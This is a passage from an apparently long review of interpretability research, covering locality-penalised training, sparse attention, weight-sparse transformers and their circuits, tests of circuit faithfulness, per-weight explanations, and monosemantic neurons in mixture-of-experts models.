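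Deleting the faint weights and measuring the loss shows how much they matter. Liu and colleagues did this for a small network that computes x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. At a given number of remaining weights, networks trained with the locality penalty had a lower loss than those trained with an ordinary L1 penalty. The visible connections did most of the computation here. Adding swaps made the diagram clearer but didn't improve the pruning results, as expected, because swaps only rearrange neurons. Other networks have weights of exactly zero for most connections, which avoids the problem of faint weights.

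### Separate clusters and separate functions

Clusters can share a task even when few connections link them. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two groups of 100 neurons. Each group saw its own handwritten digit, and the network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other group a single bit.

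The researchers varied the number of connections between the groups and measured specialisation in three ways. In one test, they retrained only the final connections from a five-neuron bottleneck and checked which digit each group could identify. With about 18% of the possible connections between the groups, the network scored 0.35 out of a maximum of 0.5 on a standard measure of modular wiring, but the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three specialisation measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained (fewer than 100 in each direction).

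Some networks do develop clearly separate functions. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to move around a grid, using a distance penalty and neuron swaps similar to BIMT's. They identified modules automatically and disabled them one at a time. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling another, in a different network, reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the separation was less clean, and disabling one module reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

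The difference from modular addition may come from the tasks. Moving along one axis is largely independent of moving along another, so the penalty can separate functions that are already separable. Modular addition has no similarly obvious division.

These networks also performed worse. At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two environments with moving obstacles, and by 0.8% in the one without. As the penalty grew stronger, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of obstacles. So they were probably simpler partly because they could do less.

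Soligo and colleagues also used the method on the video game Pong and saw strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. This suggested that the network relied on the opponent always following the ball and would struggle against a different strategy, a weakness an earlier study had found in Pong agents. When they retrained the network without that input, its performance dropped only slightly. The sparse drawing helped people predict a failure, which is a better sign of legibility than having few lines.

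### Finding circuits in an MNIST network

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT makes circuits easier to find. He trained five digit classifiers, including an ordinary one, one with only an L1 penalty and one with BIMT. To look for a circuit that detects circles, he compared pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. His program copied each neuron's activation from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3 and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to that for an 8. He used the same method to look for a circuit that detects straight lines.

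The main score was the difference between the outputs of the circuit and the whole network, where lower is better.

| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.955 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.986 |

BIMT beat the L1 penalty on circles but was no better on lines, so much of the gain over the ordinary network may come from sparsity alone. On images of 3s and 8s, the BIMT circuit was 97.04% accurate and the L1 circuit 96.08%. On circles, BIMT reduced search time by less than 2% compared with the ordinary network.

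The intervals come from resampling images, not from retraining the networks, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs. The output differences also depend on the scale of each network's outputs, which a weight penalty may reduce. More fundamentally, the experiment measures how easily a program can find a small circuit, not whether a person can understand it. A circuit that distinguishes 3 from 8 might detect closed circles or just ink on the left side. Nainani warns that modular training could leave every neuron polysemantic, in which case a small circuit would not be interpretable, and leaves that question to future work.

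### Locality in larger models

Later researchers trained larger models with spatial constraints, mostly to make them resemble the brain. *TopoNets* (2025) describes a 125-million-parameter language model that scored comparably to the ordinary version on a language test. Its penalty encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights, rather than penalising the length of each connection. *Topoformer* (2025) restricts attention to local connections and reports spatial organisation in a BERT language model without a significant loss in performance. *TopoLM* (2024) states that its main goal is to test a principle of brain organisation, not to improve benchmark scores. These results suggest that spatial constraints can work beyond toy problems, but they don't show that the models are easier to understand.

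In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) tested the interpretability of image classifiers trained with the TopoNets penalty. For each of 20 image classes, they found the 16 neurons that the class activated most and copied those activations into a run on an image of another class. In the ordinary network, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random neurons. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79. But the neurons were no more selective for particular classes, scoring 0.236 compared with 0.234, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

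The effect was also only weakly spatial, because the 16 neurons were 6% closer together than in the ordinary network. Ranka and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders needed fewer active units to describe the penalised network, a possible sign of reduced superposition. But in one set of autoencoders, an average of about 1,190 of the 1,536 units were active for the penalised network, compared with about 1,300 for the ordinary one. We can learn little about individual features from an autoencoder that uses most of its units at once. Accuracy also accounts statistically for much of the difference, and the researchers didn't compare networks at matched accuracy.

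### Sparse attention

Sparse attention raises a similar question about what a simple picture leaves out. Softmax gives every token some weight, but sparsemax can set weights to exactly zero. With scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If a model attends to only two words, those words do not necessarily explain its decision.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on models that classify text by sentiment or topic. Attention in these models acts on vectors that earlier layers compute from the words, and each vector can contain information from many words. The researchers measured how widely the influence on each vector was spread, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91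 with sparsemax, so attending to a few vectors didn't mean relying on a few words.

They also found that, on film reviews, attention weights matched the importance of words less well as attention became sparser. They suggest that sparse attention may spread information across other vectors inside the model, which would be a form of relocation, but they didn't trace the information. They say that sparser attention spread the influence of words on the output more widely, but the negative correlations they report imply the opposite under their own definition of the sparsity setting. They also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did make explanations more useful.

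Newer methods make attention sparse throughout a model. Barez and colleagues describe how Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a trained language model to remove unnecessary attention connections. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports that the resulting circuits for particular tasks had up to 97 times fewer connections. This is strong evidence of sparser communication between positions in the text, but the number of connections doesn't measure how complicated the vectors sent along them are.

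### What would show relocation

To look for relocation in a BIMT network, researchers could compare it with an ordinary network at the same loss and check whether

- the faint weights together carry more of the performance than the same share of small weights in the ordinary network;
- a known quantity, such as w in the regression task, has changed from a linear code to a nonlinear one;
- the modules depend more on one another at the output;
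- attention patterns have become harder to predict from the text.

None of the locality studies makes this comparison, so relocation by a locality penalty remains possible but undemonstrated.

The closest experiment uses a different constraint. Senthil Kumar repeatedly cut the least important connections between attention heads and MLP layers in language models of up to 4 billion parameters. After each cut, he trained a small set of extra weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. Across four behaviours, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those he found in the unmodified models.

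He then removed each circuit and left the rest of the model intact. When the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.52, about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. If the model had kept a working copy of the procedure outside the circuit, accuracy should have stayed high. The circuits for the other three behaviours didn't become harder to find, so the simplification doesn't seem to have come at their expense.

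But the count treats each attention head and each MLP layer as a single part, however complicated it is inside, and excludes the extra weights. A model could therefore have fewer connections between its parts because each part now does more. Applying the same removal test to a locality-trained network would show whether its visible modules produce the behaviour, but researchers would still have to examine the computation inside them.

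## Transformers with mostly zero weights

A locality penalty leaves most connections weak, whereas weight sparsity sets most of them to exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The circuits that perform simple tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. Drori (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, 2026) repeated the experiment with broadly similar results, but found reasons to doubt that the small circuits describe what the whole models do.

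### Training with exact zeros

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have eight layers, 2,048 channels (coordinates) in the residual stream and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. They were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Every training step ends by keeping the largest weights in each matrix and setting the rest to zero. The share kept is the same for every matrix, including the embedding, and falls from 100% to its target during the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because training still updates it and the update may make it one of the largest in its matrix.

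A milder constraint applies to the activations. Whenever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes a result or writes it back, only the largest quarter of the activations pass through. Gao and colleagues note that this doesn't directly make the residual stream sparse, since the stream is the sum of what many layers write. They also replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without centring it, so a channel at zero stays at zero.

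Widening such a network doesn't require adding nonzero weights. Doubling the number of channels and neurons quadruples the size of each MLP matrix, so with the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has on average half as many connections. Features then have more room to occupy separate neurons, but describing the network requires specifying which of a larger set of possible weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits by making a network of fixed size sparser, but its loss rose. Widening the network at a fixed number of nonzero weights also shrank its circuits, and its loss fell.

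### What a zero rules out

In an ordinary network, features whose directions overlap also share connections. Suppose the directions of features A and B have a dot product of 0.1, and the network reads along A's direction to connect A to some output with a strength of 5. B is then connected to the same output with a strength of 0.5, whether or not that is useful. Researchers call these by-products interference weights. Someone who finds a connection of 0.5 can't easily tell whether the network relies on it or whether it is only a by-product.

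If each feature has its own neuron or channel, a weight of exactly zero between two of them means that neither directly affects the other on any input. A short post from the OpenAI project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes this as the method's big advantage because it is a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse and include no interference weights.

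The guarantee is weaker when a feature is spread over, say, ten channels, because we can then infer less about the connections between features from zeros between individual channels. Channels can also affect each other without any weight between them. In an attention head, the softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the scores of all the tokens, and RMSNorm divides every channel by a number that depends on all the channels. Exact zeros therefore leave less room for hidden interactions than small weights do, but they don't rule them out.

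### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string.

They treat the network as a graph. A node is a neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. These units are much finer than the whole attention heads and MLP layers that Senthil Kumar counted, so no single part of a small circuit can contain a complicated computation.

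To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to lower a combination of the task's loss and the number of nodes left on. The method keeps the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. It then rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores, because pruning leaves its probabilities badly calibrated. The researchers say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

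The 16-fold difference is in the number of edges, averaged over the tasks. The sparse and dense models in this comparison had about the same loss on the training distribution, so the sparse model's smaller circuits aren't the result of worse overall performance. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues removed each circuit and left everything else in place. Performance on the task fell severely, so the model doesn't keep a full working copy of the procedure elsewhere.

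These measurements cover 20 simple behaviours. They wouldn't show whether the rest of the network had become more tangled, perhaps in its handling of long functions or unusual libraries.

### The circuit that closes a quotation

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues explain in detail has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs the quotation task almost perfectly. When a Python function call opens with a string, the model reads the parenthesis and the quotation mark as one token.

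1. The first MLP layer reads the embedding of the opening token. One neuron responds positively to both kinds of quotation mark and writes to a "quote detector" channel. Another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one, and writes to a "quote type" channel.
2. At the last token of the string, a head in a later layer computes a query that is always positive. Its keys come from the quote detector, so the opening token gets the highest score.
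3. The head's values come from the quote type channel. It therefore brings a positive number to the last token if the string opened with a double mark, and a negative number if it opened with a single one.
4. A positive number raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative number raises that of the single one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score is 5 at the opening token and 0 at each of nine others. Softmax gives the opening token a weight of 148/(148 + 9), or 0.94. If the opening token's value is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, the head writes about 1.9 or −1.9, and the other nine tokens contribute nothing.

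The researchers tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all training text. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The claim is therefore a good approximation, but the explanation omits some small use of the query.

The circuit's two neurons, key channel and value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning on ordinary code as on the task. One output node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues say they picked it as an especially clean example.

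### A circuit that predicted a failure

In the bracket task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head whose query is almost zero gives every earlier token the same weight, so it writes the detector's average over the whole text, which the model uses as its measure of nesting depth. A second head uses this depth as its query to produce a yes-or-no answer. Its attention stays on an attention sink, a fixed option that absorbs attention when nothing else scores highly, unless the depth is large enough to move it to the tokens. When the attention moves to the tokens, the head favours two closing brackets.

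Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets. Suppose, for simplicity, that the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the second head's threshold is 0.075.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
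| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. Long nested lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, and the errors followed the strength of the depth channel. The same trick worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability.

The explanation correctly predicted behaviour on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence that it is right. The dense models' failure suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although a different mechanism could also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have difficulty with largely the same tokens.

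The drawing of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simpler than what the model contains. A second attention layer writes a similar signal to the depth channel, and the researchers removed it and rescaled the first layer's output to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested whether the second layer was redundant. Deleting it raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing its output with a scaled copy of the first layer's raised the loss by 0.0007, so about a sixth of its effect was not a copy. The six main channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the drawing have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

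Gao and colleagues' account of their third circuit is less complete, and they call it a rough schematic. The circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigned its value, and a second head later uses the name to retrieve the type.

### The cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Part of the gap is due to hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on its other units. The fast units handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it, and they don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. The documented drawback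 of their smaller circuits is therefore mostly extra computation, the fourth outcome in the earlier comparison.

Even with the extra compute, concepts in the more complex tasks are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. Their networks may be too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of units in sparse autoencoders. Or a little superposition across small groups of nodes may always lower the loss, in which case widening the networks would not remove it. They also suggest combining weight sparsity with expert routing.

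Gao and colleagues also could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even if the method worked perfectly at larger scales, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, because the unit of explanation is so small. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they respond. The depth channel has different levels for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one, so it isn't enough to label when it is active.

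One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to use them to explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between it and a dense model at every layer. They then changed the channel that tracks quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these two results preliminary.

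In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for circuits in an ordinary model without using a second one. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, and search for circuits among the units between A and B. On models with up to 27 billion parameters, their method found circuits with fewer connections than competing methods did at the same approximation accuracy. Because the method leaves the original model unchanged, it can't move the model's computation elsewhere. Whatever AB doesn't capture remains unexplained, like the error of a sparse autoencoder. These errors can build up when the method replaces many matrices, so when Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices, they retrained the nonzero entries to reduce the loss.

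### Do the circuits describe the model?

A pruned circuit shows that some subset of the network can do the task, but the complete network may do it differently. Drori, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, trained weight-sparse models on short English stories to test whether it does. In one task, the model continues "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In a second, it chooses a pronoun to match the first of two people named in the sentence. In a third, it ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

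The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested in several ways whether they were faithful.

Drori changed the pronoun task into a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method does find real behaviour more easily. But the model never learned the nonsense task, so the 30-node circuit shows that pruning can assemble new behaviour from existing parts.

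In one pronoun circuit, pruning removed the nodes that decide where a head attends. The original head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned head attends equally to every word, but the circuit still gives the right answer because the remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. The circuit therefore leaves out the step that the original model uses to find the name.

Pruning also changed what some nodes represent. One node responds positively to male names in the original model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another tracks the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the original model its activation at the last word doesn't depend on that name. A third detects questions only after pruning. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the original model.

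In the most telling test, Drori pruned the model on sentences about two people of different genders. A circuit can choose the correct pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 89% of the mixed-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't rely mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they relied mainly on the second rule, unlike the original model.

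Normalisation is part of the problem. Pruning removes most of what the layers write, which shortens the vector that reaches the final normalisation. Dividing by this smaller length enlarges whatever is left, so a small contribution towards the right word can decide the output. The same rescaling can bring back faint features in SoLU networks. When Drori held the divisor at its value from the unpruned model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding it fixed made the circuits generalise better in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024, so it doesn't solve the problem.

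In the discussion under the post, a researcher who works on splitting a network's parameters into components described a similar problem and a likely cause. Suppose two important nodes lie outside the circuit, and one adds 5 to the correct word's score while the other subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning treats both as irrelevant. The researcher proposed letting an adversary remove whichever combination of the discarded nodes raises the loss most. Removing only one of the pair would then reveal its importance. The adversary has to choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

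Another commenter questioned Drori's use of earlier work in which masks produced good performance even in networks with random weights. The commenter compared this to searching through scraps of metal until one works as a screw, which doesn't show that the shape of a real screw is uninformative. The exchange ended with the correction that the commenter was thinking of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which researchers train the small networks after finding them. The masks in the work Drori cited needed no further training.

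Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires that replacing an irrelevant node's activation with its value from any other input makes no difference, and that nodes with the same meaning are interchangeable. In their early experiments, even the first requirement was much harder to meet than a test that replaces activations with their averages. They argue that averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because an unnatural activation usually hurts performance. Drori's nonsense task is an inexact counterexample to this argument, because Drori replaced activations with zero instead of the average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

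The problem also occurs in ordinary transformers. An earlier post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that two well-known circuits in these models were much less faithful than claimed when tested more precisely.

Drori's tests are evidence of a problem with the pruning method, but they provide little evidence about weight-sparse training. OpenAI's bracket circuit predicted errors in the complete model, which an unfaithful circuit would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's 16-fold figure has less support, because it depends on automatic pruning in every task. A better pruning method would probably find larger circuits in both kinds of model, and nobody has shown whether the ratio would stay the same. Drori proposes testing this next.

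### Interpreting one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies what each weight does on ordinary text, without pruning. It covers the OpenAI model, Drori's sparse model and two dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and set each to zero in turn to find the passages where predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that tests the tokens near a given position. A rule for one weight might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

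A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the rest. Let L be the normal loss and L₀ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere. Let L₁ be the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies, and L₂ the loss when it works only where the rule doesn't apply. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L)/(L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L)/(L₀ − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

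Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If the rise is only 0.00004 when the weight is kept only where the rule applies, recovery is 0.9. If the rise is 0.00034 when the weight is kept only where the rule doesn't apply, inverse is 0.15. The score is 0.85, above the pass mark of 0.75. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions. A rule that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5, so chance rarely produces a pass on a weight with a measurable effect.

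The best of 100 rules may still fit chance patterns in the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each chosen rule on new text and then on ten more separate pieces. The last column below counts a weight only if its average score over those ten pieces reliably passes.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, sparse (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
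| Drori, sparse (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference abstract for the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, matching the middle column. The stricter test lowers every rate and widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found the same order of the four models when they changed the pass mark or the language model that wrote the rules, although stronger language models raised the rates by up to 30 percentage points.

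Part of the gap arises because dense and sparse models distribute computation differently across their weights. Deleting one weight from a dense model changes very little, so that weight's score is mostly noise. The result shows that single weights are the wrong unit of analysis for dense models, but not whether larger units in them are interpretable.

Some of the interpretable weights show more than a neuron's label does. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 86 input weights, 66 have effects too small to measure. Of the other 20, six respond to speech verbs, three lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and most of the rest respond to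 punctuation.

### The weights without an explanation

About 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and 90% in Drori's have no reliable rule. Some of these weights hardly matter, because deleting them changes the loss by less than the measurement noise. But this can't fully explain the missing rules, since only about a quarter of the weights with large effects have one.

Other weights probably have a role that the rules can't express. One weight in the quotation circuit matters inside an open string. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself could either open or close a string. A rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Even rules like this can't refer to a person, a grammatical subject or anything that depends on the whole text so far, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe their rates as a lower bound. The remaining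 weights may be polysemantic, affecting several unrelated kinds of text that no short rule covers.

They also write that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations, because a weight of zero does nothing and needs none. This makes the share of explained weights rise with sparsity alone. If 99% of the weights are zero, the share is 99% even if none of the rest have rules, and 99.15% if 15% of them do.

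The weights that are hardest to describe may be the ones that matter to someone looking for a learned search. A rule about nearby tokens could not describe how a network keeps track of candidates and their scores, even if every weight had a clear role. The method also identifies when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The sample came from MLP layers, so the rates don't cover the attention weights, which do much of the computation in the quotation and bracket circuits.

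### Dense parts in a sparse model

The OpenAI models contain one dense component, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million numbers. At each position, the model adds the current token's row to its output scores. The table records which tokens tend to follow which others, and Gao and colleagues included it so that this information wouldn't take up space in the MLP and attention layers.

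The table moves some of the complexity out of the rest of the network by design, which is harmless because the table is easy to read. Each entry is the amount by which one token raises or lowers the score of another. The table depends only on the current token, so it can't store anything that requires context. In the quotation task, for example, both versions of the text end in the same token, so the table adds the same scores to each.

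It would be more worrying if the complexity moved into a dense output layer. In their review of related work, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's design as a sparse core coupled to a dense output head, and write that it recovers more of the lost performance than fully sparse training. But in describing the experiments, they say Drori's pair consists of a sparse model and a separate dense one. Drori writes that the training method is almost exactly that of Gao and colleagues, whose output layer is sparse. The model therefore probably has no dense head.

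If the output head is dense, it could take over some of the sparse layers' work. It would compute each word's score as a weighted sum of all the channels, so it could add up thousands of faint signals and read features stored in overlapping directions. The sparse layers would then not need to give each feature its own channel. But a weighted sum can't detect that two features are present together, or compare two plans and pick one, so the earlier layers would still have to do that. A lower loss with a dense head would fit this account, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that predicting thousands of different words takes a lot of stored information. One test would be to train the same core with a sparse head, widen it until the losses match, and compare how many channels each word's score depends on.

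## Routing inputs to specialised experts

Weight-sparse models are slow because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights badly. A mixture-of-experts model skips whole blocks of weights, which saves computation in a way that suits the hardware better. Developers adopted the design for efficiency, not to make models readable. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures all used it. If routing also makes a network easier to read, many current models already have that benefit.

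### How the layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router computes one score per expert from the residual-stream vector h:

s = Rh

R is a learned matrix with one row per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights gᵢ, and outputs the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs:

Σ gᵢEᵢ(h)

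OLMoE, an open model, has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons in each layer and runs 8 of those experts for each token. Each layer therefore contains 65,536 neurons but computes only 8,192 per token, the same number as a layer of OLMo-1B, a related dense model, which runs every neuron on every token.

Features that never use the same expert can't interfere within an expert. Suppose a layer can run only two dimensions per token and has to store four features that never occur together. A dense layer must give them overlapping directions. With two experts of two dimensions each, the router can send features A and B to one and C and D to the other, so each feature gets its own direction within its expert. The layer stores twice as many weights and uses no more of them per token. But the router now has to tell A and B from C and D, so it does part of the work of separating features.

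Papers in this area use "monosemantic" in two senses. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) uses it to mean less superposition, or less overlap between features, whether or not the features line up with neurons. Other papers use it to mean one feature per neuron. An expert whose features are perpendicular but not aligned with its neurons is monosemantic only in the first sense.

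### Less superposition in toy experts

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the toy model of superposition with experts, each a small autoencoder, and a router that selects which experts reconstruct the input. The data had 100 equally important features, and every network had 20 dimensions in total. The dense network used all 20 on every input. The other networks had 4 experts of 5 dimensions each with one active per input, 10 experts of 2 dimensions with two active, or 20 experts of 1 dimension with five active.

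The dense network stored more features than it had dimensions. The expert networks stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and superposition fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network had the lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the abstract suggests that reducing superposition may not sacrifice performance. This difference in loss narrowed as the number of experts grew.

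The dense toy model's abrupt phase changes became gradual with two or more experts. When features were absent roughly half to 70% of the time, neighbouring settings produced a mixture of features that were ignored, had their own dimension or shared one. The researchers matched the number of active dimensions, so a network with two experts had twice the total storage of the dense one. Some of the change may come from this extra storage, and some of the mixture may come from unstable training.

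The experts didn't reliably specialise on their own. In 100 networks of ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts gave no feature a direction free of overlap. Setting the router's starting weights so that each expert began with its own set of features reduced the number to 335.

### Probing expert neurons in full-size models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for single-feature neurons in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX superscripts and function definitions, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of k neurons, with k from 1 to 64. If one neuron does as well as 64, the concept has a more or less dedicated neuron. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct. For each concept they kept the best layer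 and, in the mixture-of-experts models, the best expert.

Classifiers that used a single neuron from an expert often scored close to the maximum of 1. Those that used a single neuron from a dense model scored much lower, though the gap shrank as the classifiers used more neurons. Models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and runs about 1 billion, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B.

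The comparison favours the experts in at least two ways, though. OLMoE's score for a concept is the best of 1,024 attempts, one for each expert across its 16 layers, while OLMo-7B's is the best of 32, one per layer. OLMoE also has about three times as many MLP neurons, so the control matches it in parameters but not in neurons.

I worry more about the router's contribution to the scores than about the number of attempts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but routing can upset that balance, and they don't describe restoring it. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a classifier that always answers "verb" has an F1 of 0.95. Part of a neuron's high score could therefore come from the router, which the researchers describe as a coarse filter. Scoring the same neuron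 on all tokens, counting it as zero wherever its expert doesn't run, would show how much.

Probing also involves choosing a concept first and then searching for a neuron that detects it. The probes show that a neuron detects superscripts well, but they don't show everything else that neuron responds to.

Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as units. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert from the 20 passages where its output was largest, and another model used the label to distinguish further strong examples from those of other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8. One OLMoE expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX. But an average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, about 250,000 of the 2 million in this test, so a label based on its strongest outputs has the same weakness as the SoLU study. One failed label described completing abbreviations,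 because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, but the expert also completed "Answers", "jungle" and file paths.

### Monet and MoE-X

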